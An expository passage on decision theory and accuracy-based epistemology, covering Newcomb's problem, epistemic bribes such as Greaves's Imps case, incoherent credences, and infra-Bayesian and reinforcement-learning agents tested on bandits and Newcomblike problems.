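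Newcomb's problem can violate the assumption that a theory matters only through acts. A predictor might detect someone's decision theory from their eye movements or brain activity, and fill the box accordingly. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-box prediction if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. If CDT recommends both boxes and EDT recommends one, the average advantage of CDT is

$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

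CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, changing people's decision theory doesn't change the prediction, so Δ is 0 and CDT is ahead by $1,000. If Δ is 0.98, EDT is ahead by $979,000. Personal decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, so it does as well as CDT.

The formula helps explain the appeal of FDT, though Sjölander mentions FDT only because it uses a variable in a similar way. FDT recommends taking one box if the prediction depends on the agent's procedure and both if it doesn't, so an agent who knew how the predictor worked could make the choice that pays more in either case.

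### When the act causes the outcome

The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem because the act is correlated with a prediction that it doesn't cause. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice when, apart from the procedure that produced it, the act is correlated only with things it causes. A Runyon-style bet usually meets this condition.

Suppose the man with the deck makes the jack squirt cider only after someone accepts the bet. EDT and FDT then recommend declining, as CDT does. EDT does so because accepting is evidence that the jack will squirt, and FDT does so because setting the output of the agent's procedure to "accept" makes it squirt. Kment's theory also recommends declining, since the decision can affect whether the jack squirts.

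The table shows the advice for forecasters who want only a low Brier loss. The opponent in the last row models how the forecaster decides and guesses with 99% accuracy which side of 1/2 the forecast will be on.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold adversary who hears the forecast | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Theater appeal, with donors who follow the forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sealed deck, with an opponent who guesses the forecast | No stable forecast | 1/2 | 1/2 |

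In the first two rows, the chance of the event given a forecast equals the chance that would result from announcing that forecast, so the theories agree. None of them makes the forecaster honest about the theater.

The theories disagree again when the opponent seals the deck before hearing the forecast. EDT and FDT still treat the chance of cider as 0.99 for a forecast below 1/2 and 0.01 for any other. Their best forecast is therefore 1/2, with an expected loss of 0.25, the same as if the opponent had waited to hear it. CDT still has no stable answer, because it holds the state of the jack fixed.

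## When a belief changes the fact it is about

A forecaster who faces the threshold adversary can announce one number and privately believe another, because the adversary reacts only to the announcement. Announcing a different number doesn't help if the event depends on the credence itself, as it can when a person's confidence shows in their face or affects how well they do something.

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, takes an example from the television comedy *Arrested Development*. An out-of-work actor is auditioning for the role of a frightened prison inmate. If he thinks he won't get the part, he will be genuinely afraid, which makes him more likely to get it. If he thinks he will get it, he won't seem frightened enough. Whatever he tells the casting director, becoming more confident of success makes him less likely to succeed.

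### Accuracy as the payoff

*Epistemic decision theory* treats adopting a credence as a choice and accuracy as the payoff. Few people can choose their credences at will, but Carr notes that we can still use the theory to evaluate credences without telling anyone what to do.

Brier loss can measure inaccuracy here too, with the credence in place of the forecast. If someone has credences in several propositions, we add up the losses. A person with a credence of 0.9 in a true proposition and 0.3 in a false one has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

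Philosophers use the theory to explain why we should follow the rules of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that these arguments combine a measure of how good it is to hold a belief with a general principle of rational choice. Suppose a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2. Someone who believes two claims that can't both be true scores −1 if one of them is true and −4 if neither is. Believing neither always scores 0, so it dominates believing both. If it is irrational to choose a dominated option, it is irrational to believe both claims.

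Early arguments of this kind assumed that the facts don't depend on which beliefs a person adopts. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined what happens without that assumption. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses three of her cases, which she called Leap, Promotion and Imps.

### Leap and Promotion

In the case called Leap, Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is *x*, his chance of success is also *x*. Every credence is therefore self-consistent, because it equals the chance it produces. On a graph of chance against credence, the response function f(x) = x is the diagonal of the unit square.

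Bob's expected Brier loss is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

Suppose a man's chance of making a leap equals his credence that he will make it. The expected squared error of his credence is then 0.25 if his credence is 1/2, 0.09 if it is 0.9, and 0 if it is 0 or 1. If he is certain of success, he succeeds, and if he is certain of failure, he falls. His belief is perfectly accurate in both cases.

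William James discussed similar cases in 1896, writing that sometimes "faith creates its own verification". He argued that people can have practical reasons to believe something, and Bob has a practical reason to be confident. But if accuracy is all that counts, certainty of falling is as good as certainty of landing safely. Greaves felt torn about whether Bob must choose one of these extremes. Any credence Bob adopts will match his chance of landing safely, but only an extreme credence is sure to match the outcome.

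In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence, and she is too poor an actor to hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will get the promotion is *x*, the chance is 1 − x. Her expected loss is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x × x² = 1 − 3x + 3x².

The loss is lowest at a credence of 1/2, where it is 0.25. It rises to 0.52 at a credence of 0.2 or 0.8, and to 1 at a credence of 0 or 1. A credence of 1/2 is also the only one that matches the chance, and Greaves took it to be the only rational credence for Alice.

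Causal and evidential decision theory agree about both cases if the payoff is accuracy, because the credence causes the change in the chance.

### A bribe for denying the obvious

In the Imps example, Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her. She must form a credence that the first child is there and, for each of the other ten, a credence that the child will come out.

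If Emily is certain that the child she can see is there, each of the others has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child there, all ten others will come out, and she can be certain of that too. The table assumes that her credence that each of the other children will come out matches the chance.

| Credence in the child she sees | Chance for each of the ten others | Loss on the child she sees | Expected loss on the ten others | Total |
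|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is (1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2), which simplifies to 1 + 3x − 1.5x². It rises from 1 to 2.5 as x goes from 0 to 1, so Emily does best by completely denying what she can see. Greaves called this an *epistemic bribe*.

With *n* other children, honesty has an expected loss of *n*/4 and taking the bribe still has a loss of 1, so the bribe has the lower expected loss only if *n* is greater than four. That threshold depends on the Brier score, but Konek and Levinstein note that, for any measure of accuracy, someone could design a case where taking a bribe leads to the most accurate credences.

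Greaves argued that any reasonable measure of overall accuracy combines a person's accuracy about different propositions, and so allows a big mistake about one if it improves accuracy about ten others. Yet most people would say Emily is irrational if she looks at the child and becomes certain that no child is there.

We can change Imps to resemble Newcomb's problem. Suppose the ten children made their plans yesterday, based on a prediction that is right 99% of the time. If they expected Emily to deny the child, they all decided to come out. Otherwise, each tossed a coin to decide. Under EDT, denying the child has an expected loss of about 1.05 and admitting it has one of about 2.50, so Emily should deny the child. Under CDT, the children's plans are already fixed, so denying the child adds 1 to her loss with no benefit.

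Another change makes Imps resemble the Psychopath Button. Suppose the ten children will all respond to a denial by coming out if they like Emily, but if they dislike her, each will toss a coin to decide whether to come out, whatever she believes. To take the bribe, Emily must have credence 0 in the child she sees and credence 1 in each of the others coming out. Most people who take it are people the children dislike. Taking the bribe gives her a loss of 1 if they like her and an expected loss of 6 if they dislike her. Honesty has an expected loss of 2.5. If she starts with a credence of 0.05 that they dislike her, the bribe has an expected loss of 1.25, so CDT favors it. But deciding to take the bribe could raise that credence to 0.95 and the expected loss to 5.75, in which case CDT would favor honesty.

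### When breaking the laws of probability improves accuracy

Emily's credences are strange, but they obey the laws of probability. In 2013, Michael Caie argued that a person can sometimes be more accurate by breaking those laws.

His main examples are propositions that refer to a person's own credence. Let *A* be the proposition "my credence in *A* is below 1/2". *A* behaves like the threshold adversary, as did the earlier sentence about its own price, but the truth of *A* depends on what the person believes. Konek and Levinstein give an everyday version in which Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and certain not to otherwise.

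Credences that obey the laws of probability are *coherent*. Coherence requires someone with credence *x* in *A* to have credence 1 − *x* in its negation, not-*A*. The best coherent choice is 1/2 in each. *A* is then false, and the total loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A person with credence 1/2 in *A* and credence 1 in not-*A* does better. *A* is still false, so the credence in not-*A* is exactly right and adds no loss, and the total is 0.25.

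This is a problem for an influential 1998 argument by James Joyce, the defender of CDT discussed earlier. Joyce wanted a reason for coherence that, unlike the Dutch book argument, did not depend on betting. He proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

For credences of 1/2 in *A* and 1 in not-*A*, one such set is 1/4 and 3/4:

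| Credences in *A* and not-*A* | Loss if *A* is true | Loss if *A* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The coherent credences have a smaller loss in both columns. But someone who adopted them would have a credence below 1/2 in *A*, so *A* would be true and their loss would be 1.125. Someone with the incoherent credences makes *A* false and loses 0.25. The other two entries describe situations that can't arise, as in Ahmed's bet about the past. If we compare only the entries that can arise, the incoherent credences have the smaller loss.

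Joyce's theorem is still correct, since it compares how far credences are from the truth in each column. But Caie's example shows that the argument needs a reason to hold the column fixed when changing the credences would change the column. Caie concluded that if we should hold the most accurate credences we can, incoherent credences are sometimes rational.

### Credences that fit the world

Konek and Levinstein think that Emily should refuse the bribe and that someone who treats accuracy as the basic goal of belief can explain why. They begin with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, he has bought the wrong thing. If the detective then writes that he bought butter, her record is wrong and she should correct it.

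They hold that a credence, like the detective's record, is good to the extent that it fits the world, and that changing the world to fit it doesn't count in its favor. Even if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is valuable because it is now true, not because it caused the light.

Konek and Levinstein therefore distinguish the *act* of adopting a set of credences from the *state* of having them. We evaluate the act by how accurate the person would be if they performed it, including any effects it would have on the world, and this favors the bribe. For the state, we hold the world fixed and ask how well the credences fit it.

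Suppose Emily has credence 0 that the child she sees is there and credence 1 that each of the ten other children will come out. All ten will, so her total loss is 1. Holding the world fixed, credence 1 in all eleven claims would be better, with a loss of 0. But if she adopted those credences, each of the ten children would have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected loss would be 5. Konek and Levinstein don't count that expected loss against those credences, because it depends on what her change of mind would cause.

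On this view, a person is irrational if they prefer, or given their evidence ought to prefer, some other state to their own. The table compares the results of this test with those of choosing whichever credences would be most accurate once adopted.

| Case | Most accurate once adopted | Rational for Konek and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any credence |
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imps | 0 in the child she sees, 1 in each of the others | 1 in the child she sees, 1/2 in each of the others |
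| Caie's proposition | 1/2 in *A*, 1 in not-*A* | None |

In Leap, Bob's credence always matches his chance of success, so he has no reason to prefer a different one. In Promotion, if Alice has a credence of 0.8, her chance of promotion is 0.2, so a credence of 0.2 would fit better. But if she moved to 0.2, the chance would become 0.8. A credence of 1/2 is the only one that would give her no reason to prefer another.

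Decision theorists had good reason to stop comparing acts by holding fixed the outcomes those acts affect. Leaving the oven off saves gas whether you eat or go hungry, so by this method you should never turn the oven on. Konek and Levinstein agree that this is a bad way to decide whether to cook, but think it is the right way to compare credences.

They also point out that many actions can make your beliefs more accurate. Building the Large Hadron Collider would, and reading your sister's diary might. Leaving the diary closed isn't a failure to believe rationally, even if you care only about accuracy. On their view, Emily may likewise have a practical reason to take the bribe if she values only accuracy, but the credences she would end up with are still irrational.

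Once Emily has credence 0 that the child she sees is there and credence 1 that each of the others will come out, she will expect those credences to be perfectly accurate if she uses them to estimate their own accuracy. To address this problem, Konek and Levinstein add a principle called *Deference to Chance*. Roughly, someone who knows that their credences differ from the chances should use the chances to estimate accuracy. Given Emily's evidence, the chance that there is a child in front of her is 1, so she should prefer to believe that the child is there.

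This principle is a large part of what blocks the bribe, and Konek and Levinstein accept that it isn't fully general. If the imps instead rewarded Emily for having false credences about the chances themselves, the principle would give the wrong answer. Someone who thinks we should simply follow the evidence could say that Emily's evidence already settles what she should believe about the child, so she doesn't need to calculate accuracy at all.

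One might also object that the theory has stopped treating accuracy as a goal, because it tells Emily to refuse credences that she knows would be more accurate overall. Konek and Levinstein reply by comparing two ways to give your partner a birthday present she wants. You could pay attention to what she wants and buy that, or you could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may be more likely to make the present match her desires, but it is a bad way to choose a present. Emily's bribe likewise makes her credences match the facts in the wrong way.

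The last row of the table is also a problem, because every credence is irrational with Caie's proposition or the boss who promotes Alice exactly when her credence is below 1/2. If Alice's credence is below 1/2, she ought to prefer a credence of 1, and otherwise she ought to prefer 0. Konek and Levinstein accept this and argue that the same can be true of preferences.

In Konek and Levinstein's example, Betsy can press one of two buttons, A or B, to put money in her bank account. Sensors read her preferences, and the button she prefers pays $50 while the other pays $100. If she has no preference, A pays $10 and B pays nothing. So whatever her preferences are, she should have different ones. Konek and Levinstein blame her situation, not the standard of rationality.

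This is a reasonable defense of a standard that no one can meet in such a case. But a person who must have some credence in *A* may still want to know which credence is least bad, and the test for rational states rejects both the pair with a loss of 0.25 and the pair with a loss of 0.5. To rank the pairs by their consequences, the person would have to go back to evaluating acts.

### Evidence against accuracy

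Carr agrees that beliefs should conform to the world, but doubts that this is compatible with the view that rational belief aims at accuracy. In her main example, which has the same structure as Leap, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will succeed.

Suppose that, before she told you this, your credence in success *given* that it was true was 1/2. Under *conditionalization*, the Bayesian rule for learning, your credence should now be 1/2. But moving to 0 or 1 would maximize accuracy, because your expected loss would be 0 instead of 0.25. CDT and EDT both recommend this move if accuracy is the payoff.

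Carr gives three reasons for thinking that a credence of 1/2 is permissible:

- You might have good evidence that you will be uncertain. For example, neuroscientists could tell you from a brain scan that you are the kind of person who stays unsure in such situations.
- What the teacher tells you is symmetrical. It gives you no more reason to expect success than failure, so a credence that favors neither seems a reasonable response.
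- It would be strange for the same evidence to support complete certainty of success and complete certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

These reasons also support the verdict of Konek and Levinstein, who allow any credence in Leap. Suppose your credence in success is 1/2, and you then become 90% sure without further evidence. Their account allows the new credence because it matches your new chance of success, but the change violates conditionalization.

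Joyce offered a different defense in 2013, which Carr discusses. A causal decision theorist should accept a pill that will make them take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, if taking the pill causes the predictor to fill that box. They can still judge it irrational to leave the other box behind later. Similarly, Joyce argued, we might advise someone to adopt incoherent credences about Caie's proposition and still criticize those credences. The same distinction would let us call Emily's bribe a good choice and the resulting belief about the child irrational.

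Carr replies that Joyce's distinction doesn't help with the handstand. Moving to credence 1 leaves you with coherent and perfectly accurate credences, so the only complaint is that you got there by violating conditionalization. But if we advised you to do that to improve your accuracy, we can't then criticize you for it. The distinction therefore gives no reason to reject the advice to be certain in Leap.

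Carr calls a rule *consequentialist* if it evaluates credences by how accurate they would be if someone held them. She calls the rules behind Joyce's theorem and the accuracy argument for conditionalization *nonconsequentialist*, because they compare a set of credences with every possible world, including worlds where nobody has those credences. For Caie's proposition, a nonconsequentialist rule uses all four entries in the table of losses, while a consequentialist rule uses only the two that can arise.

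A nonconsequentialist rule also rules out taking the bribe in Imps. Emily is certain that she sees a child, so a credence of 0 that the child is there adds 1 to her loss. The rule ignores how that credence affects the other children, so it counts no gain to offset the added loss. In Leap, the same kind of rule favors the credence that conditionalization prescribes for Bob, which need not be 0 or 1.

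Carr prefers the nonconsequentialist rules, but argues that their defenders can't justify them as ways of pursuing accuracy. In the handstand example, you know that credence 1 would be perfectly accurate if you adopted it. But if your current credence is 1/2, a nonconsequentialist rule gives credence 1 an expected loss of 0.5, because it counts the worlds in which you fail. Credence 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.25, so the rule recommends it instead. This result is sensible, but it depends on giving credence 1 a loss that you know you wouldn't incur by adopting it.

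Konek and Levinstein would answer that your effect on the handstand is irrelevant to how well a credence fits the world. Carr asks why a person should care about fit with a world where they don't have that credence. On her interpretation, the rules evaluate lists of numbers, whose distance from the truth in a given world doesn't depend on whether anyone there believes them.

Carr shows that logic can itself connect a person's credences to the facts. For example, if you have a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow and are certain that you do, your belief about your own credence must be true. This complicates the view that coherence is a matter of logic, on which Joyce's theorem matters because an incoherent person does worse than some alternative in every logically possible world.

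Nonconsequentialist expected accuracy leaves out this connection. Calculated with today's credence of 1/2, the expected loss is 0.5 for being certain of your own credence and 0.25 for staying unsure. The measure therefore ranks staying unsure above being certain, even though you would be guaranteed to be right if you were certain. Carr doesn't think we must always be certain of our own credences, since psychological evidence can give us reason to doubt them. But this example makes it hard to defend nonconsequentialist rules by saying that they avoid inaccuracy that logic makes inevitable.

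### Accepting the consequences

Some philosophers have suggested measuring a credence by its distance from the chance instead of from the truth. Every credence in Leap would then be perfect, because it would match the chance. Emily would also refuse the bribe. If she had credence 1 in the child she sees and 1/2 in each of the others coming out, her credences would match the chances and her loss would be 0. Denying that the child is there would raise her loss to 1.

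But the imps could offer a better bribe. Suppose all ten children will come out if Emily denies that there is a child in front of her. Otherwise, each will come out exactly when her credence that it will is below 1/2, so each child's chance is 0 or 1. If Emily is honest about the child she sees, her lowest possible loss is again 2.5, while taking the bribe gives her a loss of 1. The new measure doesn't help with Caie's proposition either, because its truth depends directly on the credence and involves no intermediate chances.

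Carr raises a further problem for this proposal. Suppose that any credence you adopt in an event will make its chance 0.5 higher or lower than your credence, except that a credence of 0.79 will make the chance exactly 0.79. You would get closest to the chance by adopting 0.79, but that doesn't mean your evidence supports the event to that degree.

A consequentialist can instead accept the strange results. Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, compares them with counterexamples to consequentialist theories in ethics. If a simple theory gives reasonable answers in most ordinary cases, it might show that our opinions about unusual cases are wrong. Caie therefore doubts that epistemic bribes, incoherent credences and violations of conditionalization decisively refute the view that we should adopt whatever credences best promote accuracy. He calls it a delicate question whether they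 are counterexamples or surprising discoveries.

This reply is more convincing for Caie's proposition than for Imps. Carr grants that no option looks attractive in a case like Caie's, where a person can either be incoherent or have coherent credences that they will want to revise as soon as they notice them. But Emily has an obvious alternative to denying that the child is there. She can believe that the child is there, and she can hold that belief steadily.

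Caie raises a different objection to consequentialism about credences, which he thinks applies much more widely. To calculate the expected accuracy of adopting a credence, a person needs credences about how accurate they would be if they adopted it. People can't always consider every way accuracy might depend on that choice. To use an invented example, a young child might have opinions about rain without being able to think about how accurate a credence would be.

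If the expected values are undefined, the theory can't pick out the credences with the highest value. Caie argues that it must then allow every credence, forbid every credence, or hold that the question of rationality doesn't apply. None of these options lets us say that the child would be more rational to expect rain under dark clouds than under a clear sky.

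## Worst-case planning and experiments with learning agents

Most of the methods described so far require a credence about everything that affects the result. But a person may have no idea how an opponent makes choices, and no good reason to prefer one guess to another. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that one can't reasonably assign probabilities to. One way to handle it is to describe only the features of the world one understands, leave the rest open, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

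### Incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applied this idea to forecasting. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. An *incomplete model* is a set of such hypotheses that share some feature but can otherwise differ. In one of Kosoy's examples, the outcomes come in pairs, and the second outcome in each pair always repeats the first. The model allows anything to determine the first.

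Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, there is a forecasting method that learns every listed model that is true of the environment. With probability 1, its forecasts come arbitrarily close to agreeing with each of those models. In the example with pairs, the forecaster becomes almost certain that the second outcome will match the first.

This holds even if an opponent hears the forecast before choosing whatever the model leaves open. Suppose the threshold adversary chooses the first outcome in each pair. The forecaster still has a Brier loss of at least 0.25 on every first outcome, but the loss on the second outcomes approaches zero. A Bayesian who added the adversary's whole sequence to the prior would change the forecasts, and therefore the sequence. The incomplete model avoids this circularity because it doesn't predict the first outcomes.

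The proof uses an imaginary betting market like the one in logical induction, where no gambler can make unlimited profits. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it picks one of the three at random. Each number then has at least a 0.1 chance of appearing, whatever the sensor is measuring. If the forecaster gives 0 a probability of only 0.04, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a ticket worth at least 10 cents on average. The forecast therefore can't keep returning to 0.04.

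This requires the set of hypotheses to be *convex*, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. There is then always a profitable bet against a forecast outside the set. The theorem shows that a suitable forecaster exists, but Kosoy doesn't analyze how much computation it would need. Its guarantee is also weaker than the Blackwell–Dubins theorem's, which covers the entire future at once, because someone has to choose in advance roughly how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable.

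### From forecasting to acting

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this approach to agents that act. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any hypothesis in the set. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. An agent can also give ordinary prior weights to several incomplete models, so it can average where it trusts its probabilities and consider the worst case where it doesn't.

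Worst-case planners can have trouble sticking to their plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and you win $1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, they tell you so, and you can still win $1 by correctly guessing whether it is red or black. If you plan to guess black, your chance of winning is 60/90 whatever the proportions. If you plan to guess red, it could be as low as 30/90, because there might be no yellow balls. The best plan is therefore to guess black.

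You then learn that the ball isn't yellow. If you update each possible mix by Bayes' rule and consider the worst case again, the lowest chance of black is 0, because there might be no black balls, and the lowest chance of red is 1/3. You would switch to red, even though you had planned for this situation.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the switch by keeping the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe how each hypothesis carries this value as an "offset". If the urn held *y* yellow balls, the offset is *y*/90, and guessing black is worth (60 − *y*)/90 + *y*/90 = 60/90. This total is the same for every mix, so you keep to the plan.

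### Newcomb's problem as an incomplete model

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* represents Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor by leaving the prediction unspecified. If the agent's act doesn't match the prediction, the model treats the result as a logical contradiction and gives it a loss of 0, the best possible score, so a worst-case planner ignores it. A loss of 0 also stands for receiving $1,000,000, and a loss of 1 for $1,000.

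| Policy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes only the closed box because the model rules out mistaken predictions. Without that restriction, the worst case would be an empty closed box, so a pessimistic agent would take both boxes to get $1,000 instead of nothing.

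This device is called the "Nirvana trick" because an agent that proves the predictor wrong gets a perfect score. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* objected that the trick only disguises an EDT agent that gives zero credence to mistaken predictions. According to the reply, this is true for Newcomb's problem, but the two theories give different answers in counterfactual mugging.

In that problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $100. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because it still counts the tails branch and a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. In the earlier termite letter case, it refuses to pay, as FDT recommends.

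Kosoy told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. But the theory has trouble with the transparent Newcomb problem, where the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent plans to leave the $1,000, but the predictor expects it to take both boxes. The predictor leaves the second box empty, so the agent never sees two full boxes and its behavior never contradicts the prediction. The worst case is therefore an empty box whatever the agent plans. Under the theory, the agent therefore has no reason to prefer leaving the $1,000.

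*Formalizing Newcombian problems* traces the failure to the violation of a condition called *pseudocausality*. The condition roughly requires that an agent following a worse policy have some chance of reaching a situation where the best policy would call for a different action. Occasional mistakes by the predictor can restore this condition. Suppose the predictor fills the second box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that plays repeatedly will eventually see two full boxes, leave the $1,000 and contradict the prediction. After *n* rounds, the hypothesis that the predictor always expects the agent to take both has only 0.99ⁿ of its original weight, which is below 1% after 500 rounds. With enough rounds, leaving the $1,000 becomes the better policy.

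### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. Most of their tests used two-armed bandits, which are like slot machines with two levers that pay out at different rates. When they gave the agent a single ordinary prior and no Knightian uncertainty, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

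In a second test, the first arm's chance of paying 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's was between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly an opponent, chose new chances each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. At worst, this averages 0.3 less per round than the better arm, while always pulling the first arm could average 0.5 less. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread credence evenly over the permitted range would also have chosen the second arm.

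The researchers also tested a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was lower, which is the most profitable policy. They had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An EDT agent would take one box here too, so the test doesn't show an advantage over EDT.

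The most informative test was a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In a "risky" world, the arm with the higher probability also had a small chance of losing 1,000, while in a "safe" world it had no such risk. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered the worse of the two possibilities. The table gives regret relative to an agent that knew everything about the world.

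| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.99 | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and far better than the one with a badly mistaken prior. Letting the mistaken agent explore more, through Thompson sampling, reduced its median regret only to 595.2. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 99 times the Bayesian agent's.

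The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and only decisions that don't affect later rounds, so it hasn't been tested on the kind of complicated environment that motivated the theory. Aryal and colleagues also note that its regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The price of caution

These results give some support to the complaint that worst-case planning is too cautious. In a safe world, pulling the worse arm yields 0.4 less reward on average than pulling the better one, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times. The better arm's average reward is only 0.7, so the agent gave up more than half of the reward it could have earned to avoid a trap that was absent from 99% of worlds.

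A Bayesian agent could have avoided the trap by starting with slightly more doubt that the world was safe. The reported figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull in a risky world, which makes the trapped arm worth 9.6 less per pull than the other arm. In a safe world, the trapped arm is worth 0.4 more. An agent that knows which arm is which should therefore avoid the trapped arm when its credence in a risky world is above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. The Bayesian that did so badly in risky worlds started at 1%, and its failure is a good argument against such extreme confidence.

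An agent's designer may not know which dangers deserve that extra doubt. Worst-case planning then offers protection without exact probabilities, but the designer still has to decide which possibilities to include. If they include every conceivable disaster, all policies may have the same worst case, and the rule then gives no guidance.

Forecasting shows why it helps for a model to leave only part of the world unspecified. If a forecaster announces probability p and assumes that an opponent may choose any outcome, the worst-case Brier loss is the larger of p² and (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 1/2, as it was against the threshold adversary, but a weather office that announced a 1/2 chance of rain every day would be useless. If the office knows that rain follows a certain cloud formation at least 90% of the time, it can include this in an incomplete model and announce at least 0.9 on those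 days.

Worst-case planning can lead to strange decisions even with a well-chosen set. Suppose one option pays exactly $40, and another pays somewhere between $39 and $99. A worst-case planner chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of $59 to avoid a possible loss of $1. A planner minimizing the greatest possible regret would choose the second, and Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung have proposed a rule of this kind. A commenter on *Formalizing Newcombian problems* replied that such rules don't work well with learning, because an agent would need an unmanageable amount of data once its acts affected later situations. This is a practical reason to use worst-case rewards instead of regret, but it doesn't make the $40 option more attractive.

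### Learning the value of each act

The infra-Bayesian agent knew the rules of Newcomb's problem from the start. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to learn from experience when their rewards depend partly on their own policies. It focuses on *value-based* learners, which estimate the average reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

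In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the agent takes one box and fills the closed box with the same probability. Taking only that box pays 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both pays 15 or 5. Suppose a learner takes one box 90% of the time:

1. The closed box is full 90% of the time, so taking only that box pays 9 on average.
2. On the other 10% of rounds, the learner takes both boxes, and these rounds pay 14 on average.
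3. The learner concludes that taking both is better and does it more often.
4. The predictor fills the box less often, so both averages fall, but taking both still pays 5 more.

The learner ends up taking both boxes and earning 5 per round, although it could earn 10 by always taking one. This happens because the predictor can predict how often the learner will experiment but not when. If the predictor could foresee each act, the learner would usually earn less when it took both boxes than when it took one, and it would settle on taking one.

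Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate, it eventually almost always chooses the act that looks best, and its policy converges, then the final policy must be ratifiable. This means that no other act would pay more while the agent follows that policy. Otherwise, the learner would eventually notice the better act and switch. The result can fail for a learner that stops experimenting too early. If it has settled on one box and never tries taking both, it won't discover that taking both would pay 5 more.

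Self-driving cars could face the same problem. Suppose a company has its cars drive carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so the trial may show that careful driving prevents many accidents and makes trips only slightly longer. If the company then has its cars always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut them off more often, which would make trips longer and remove some of the safety benefit.

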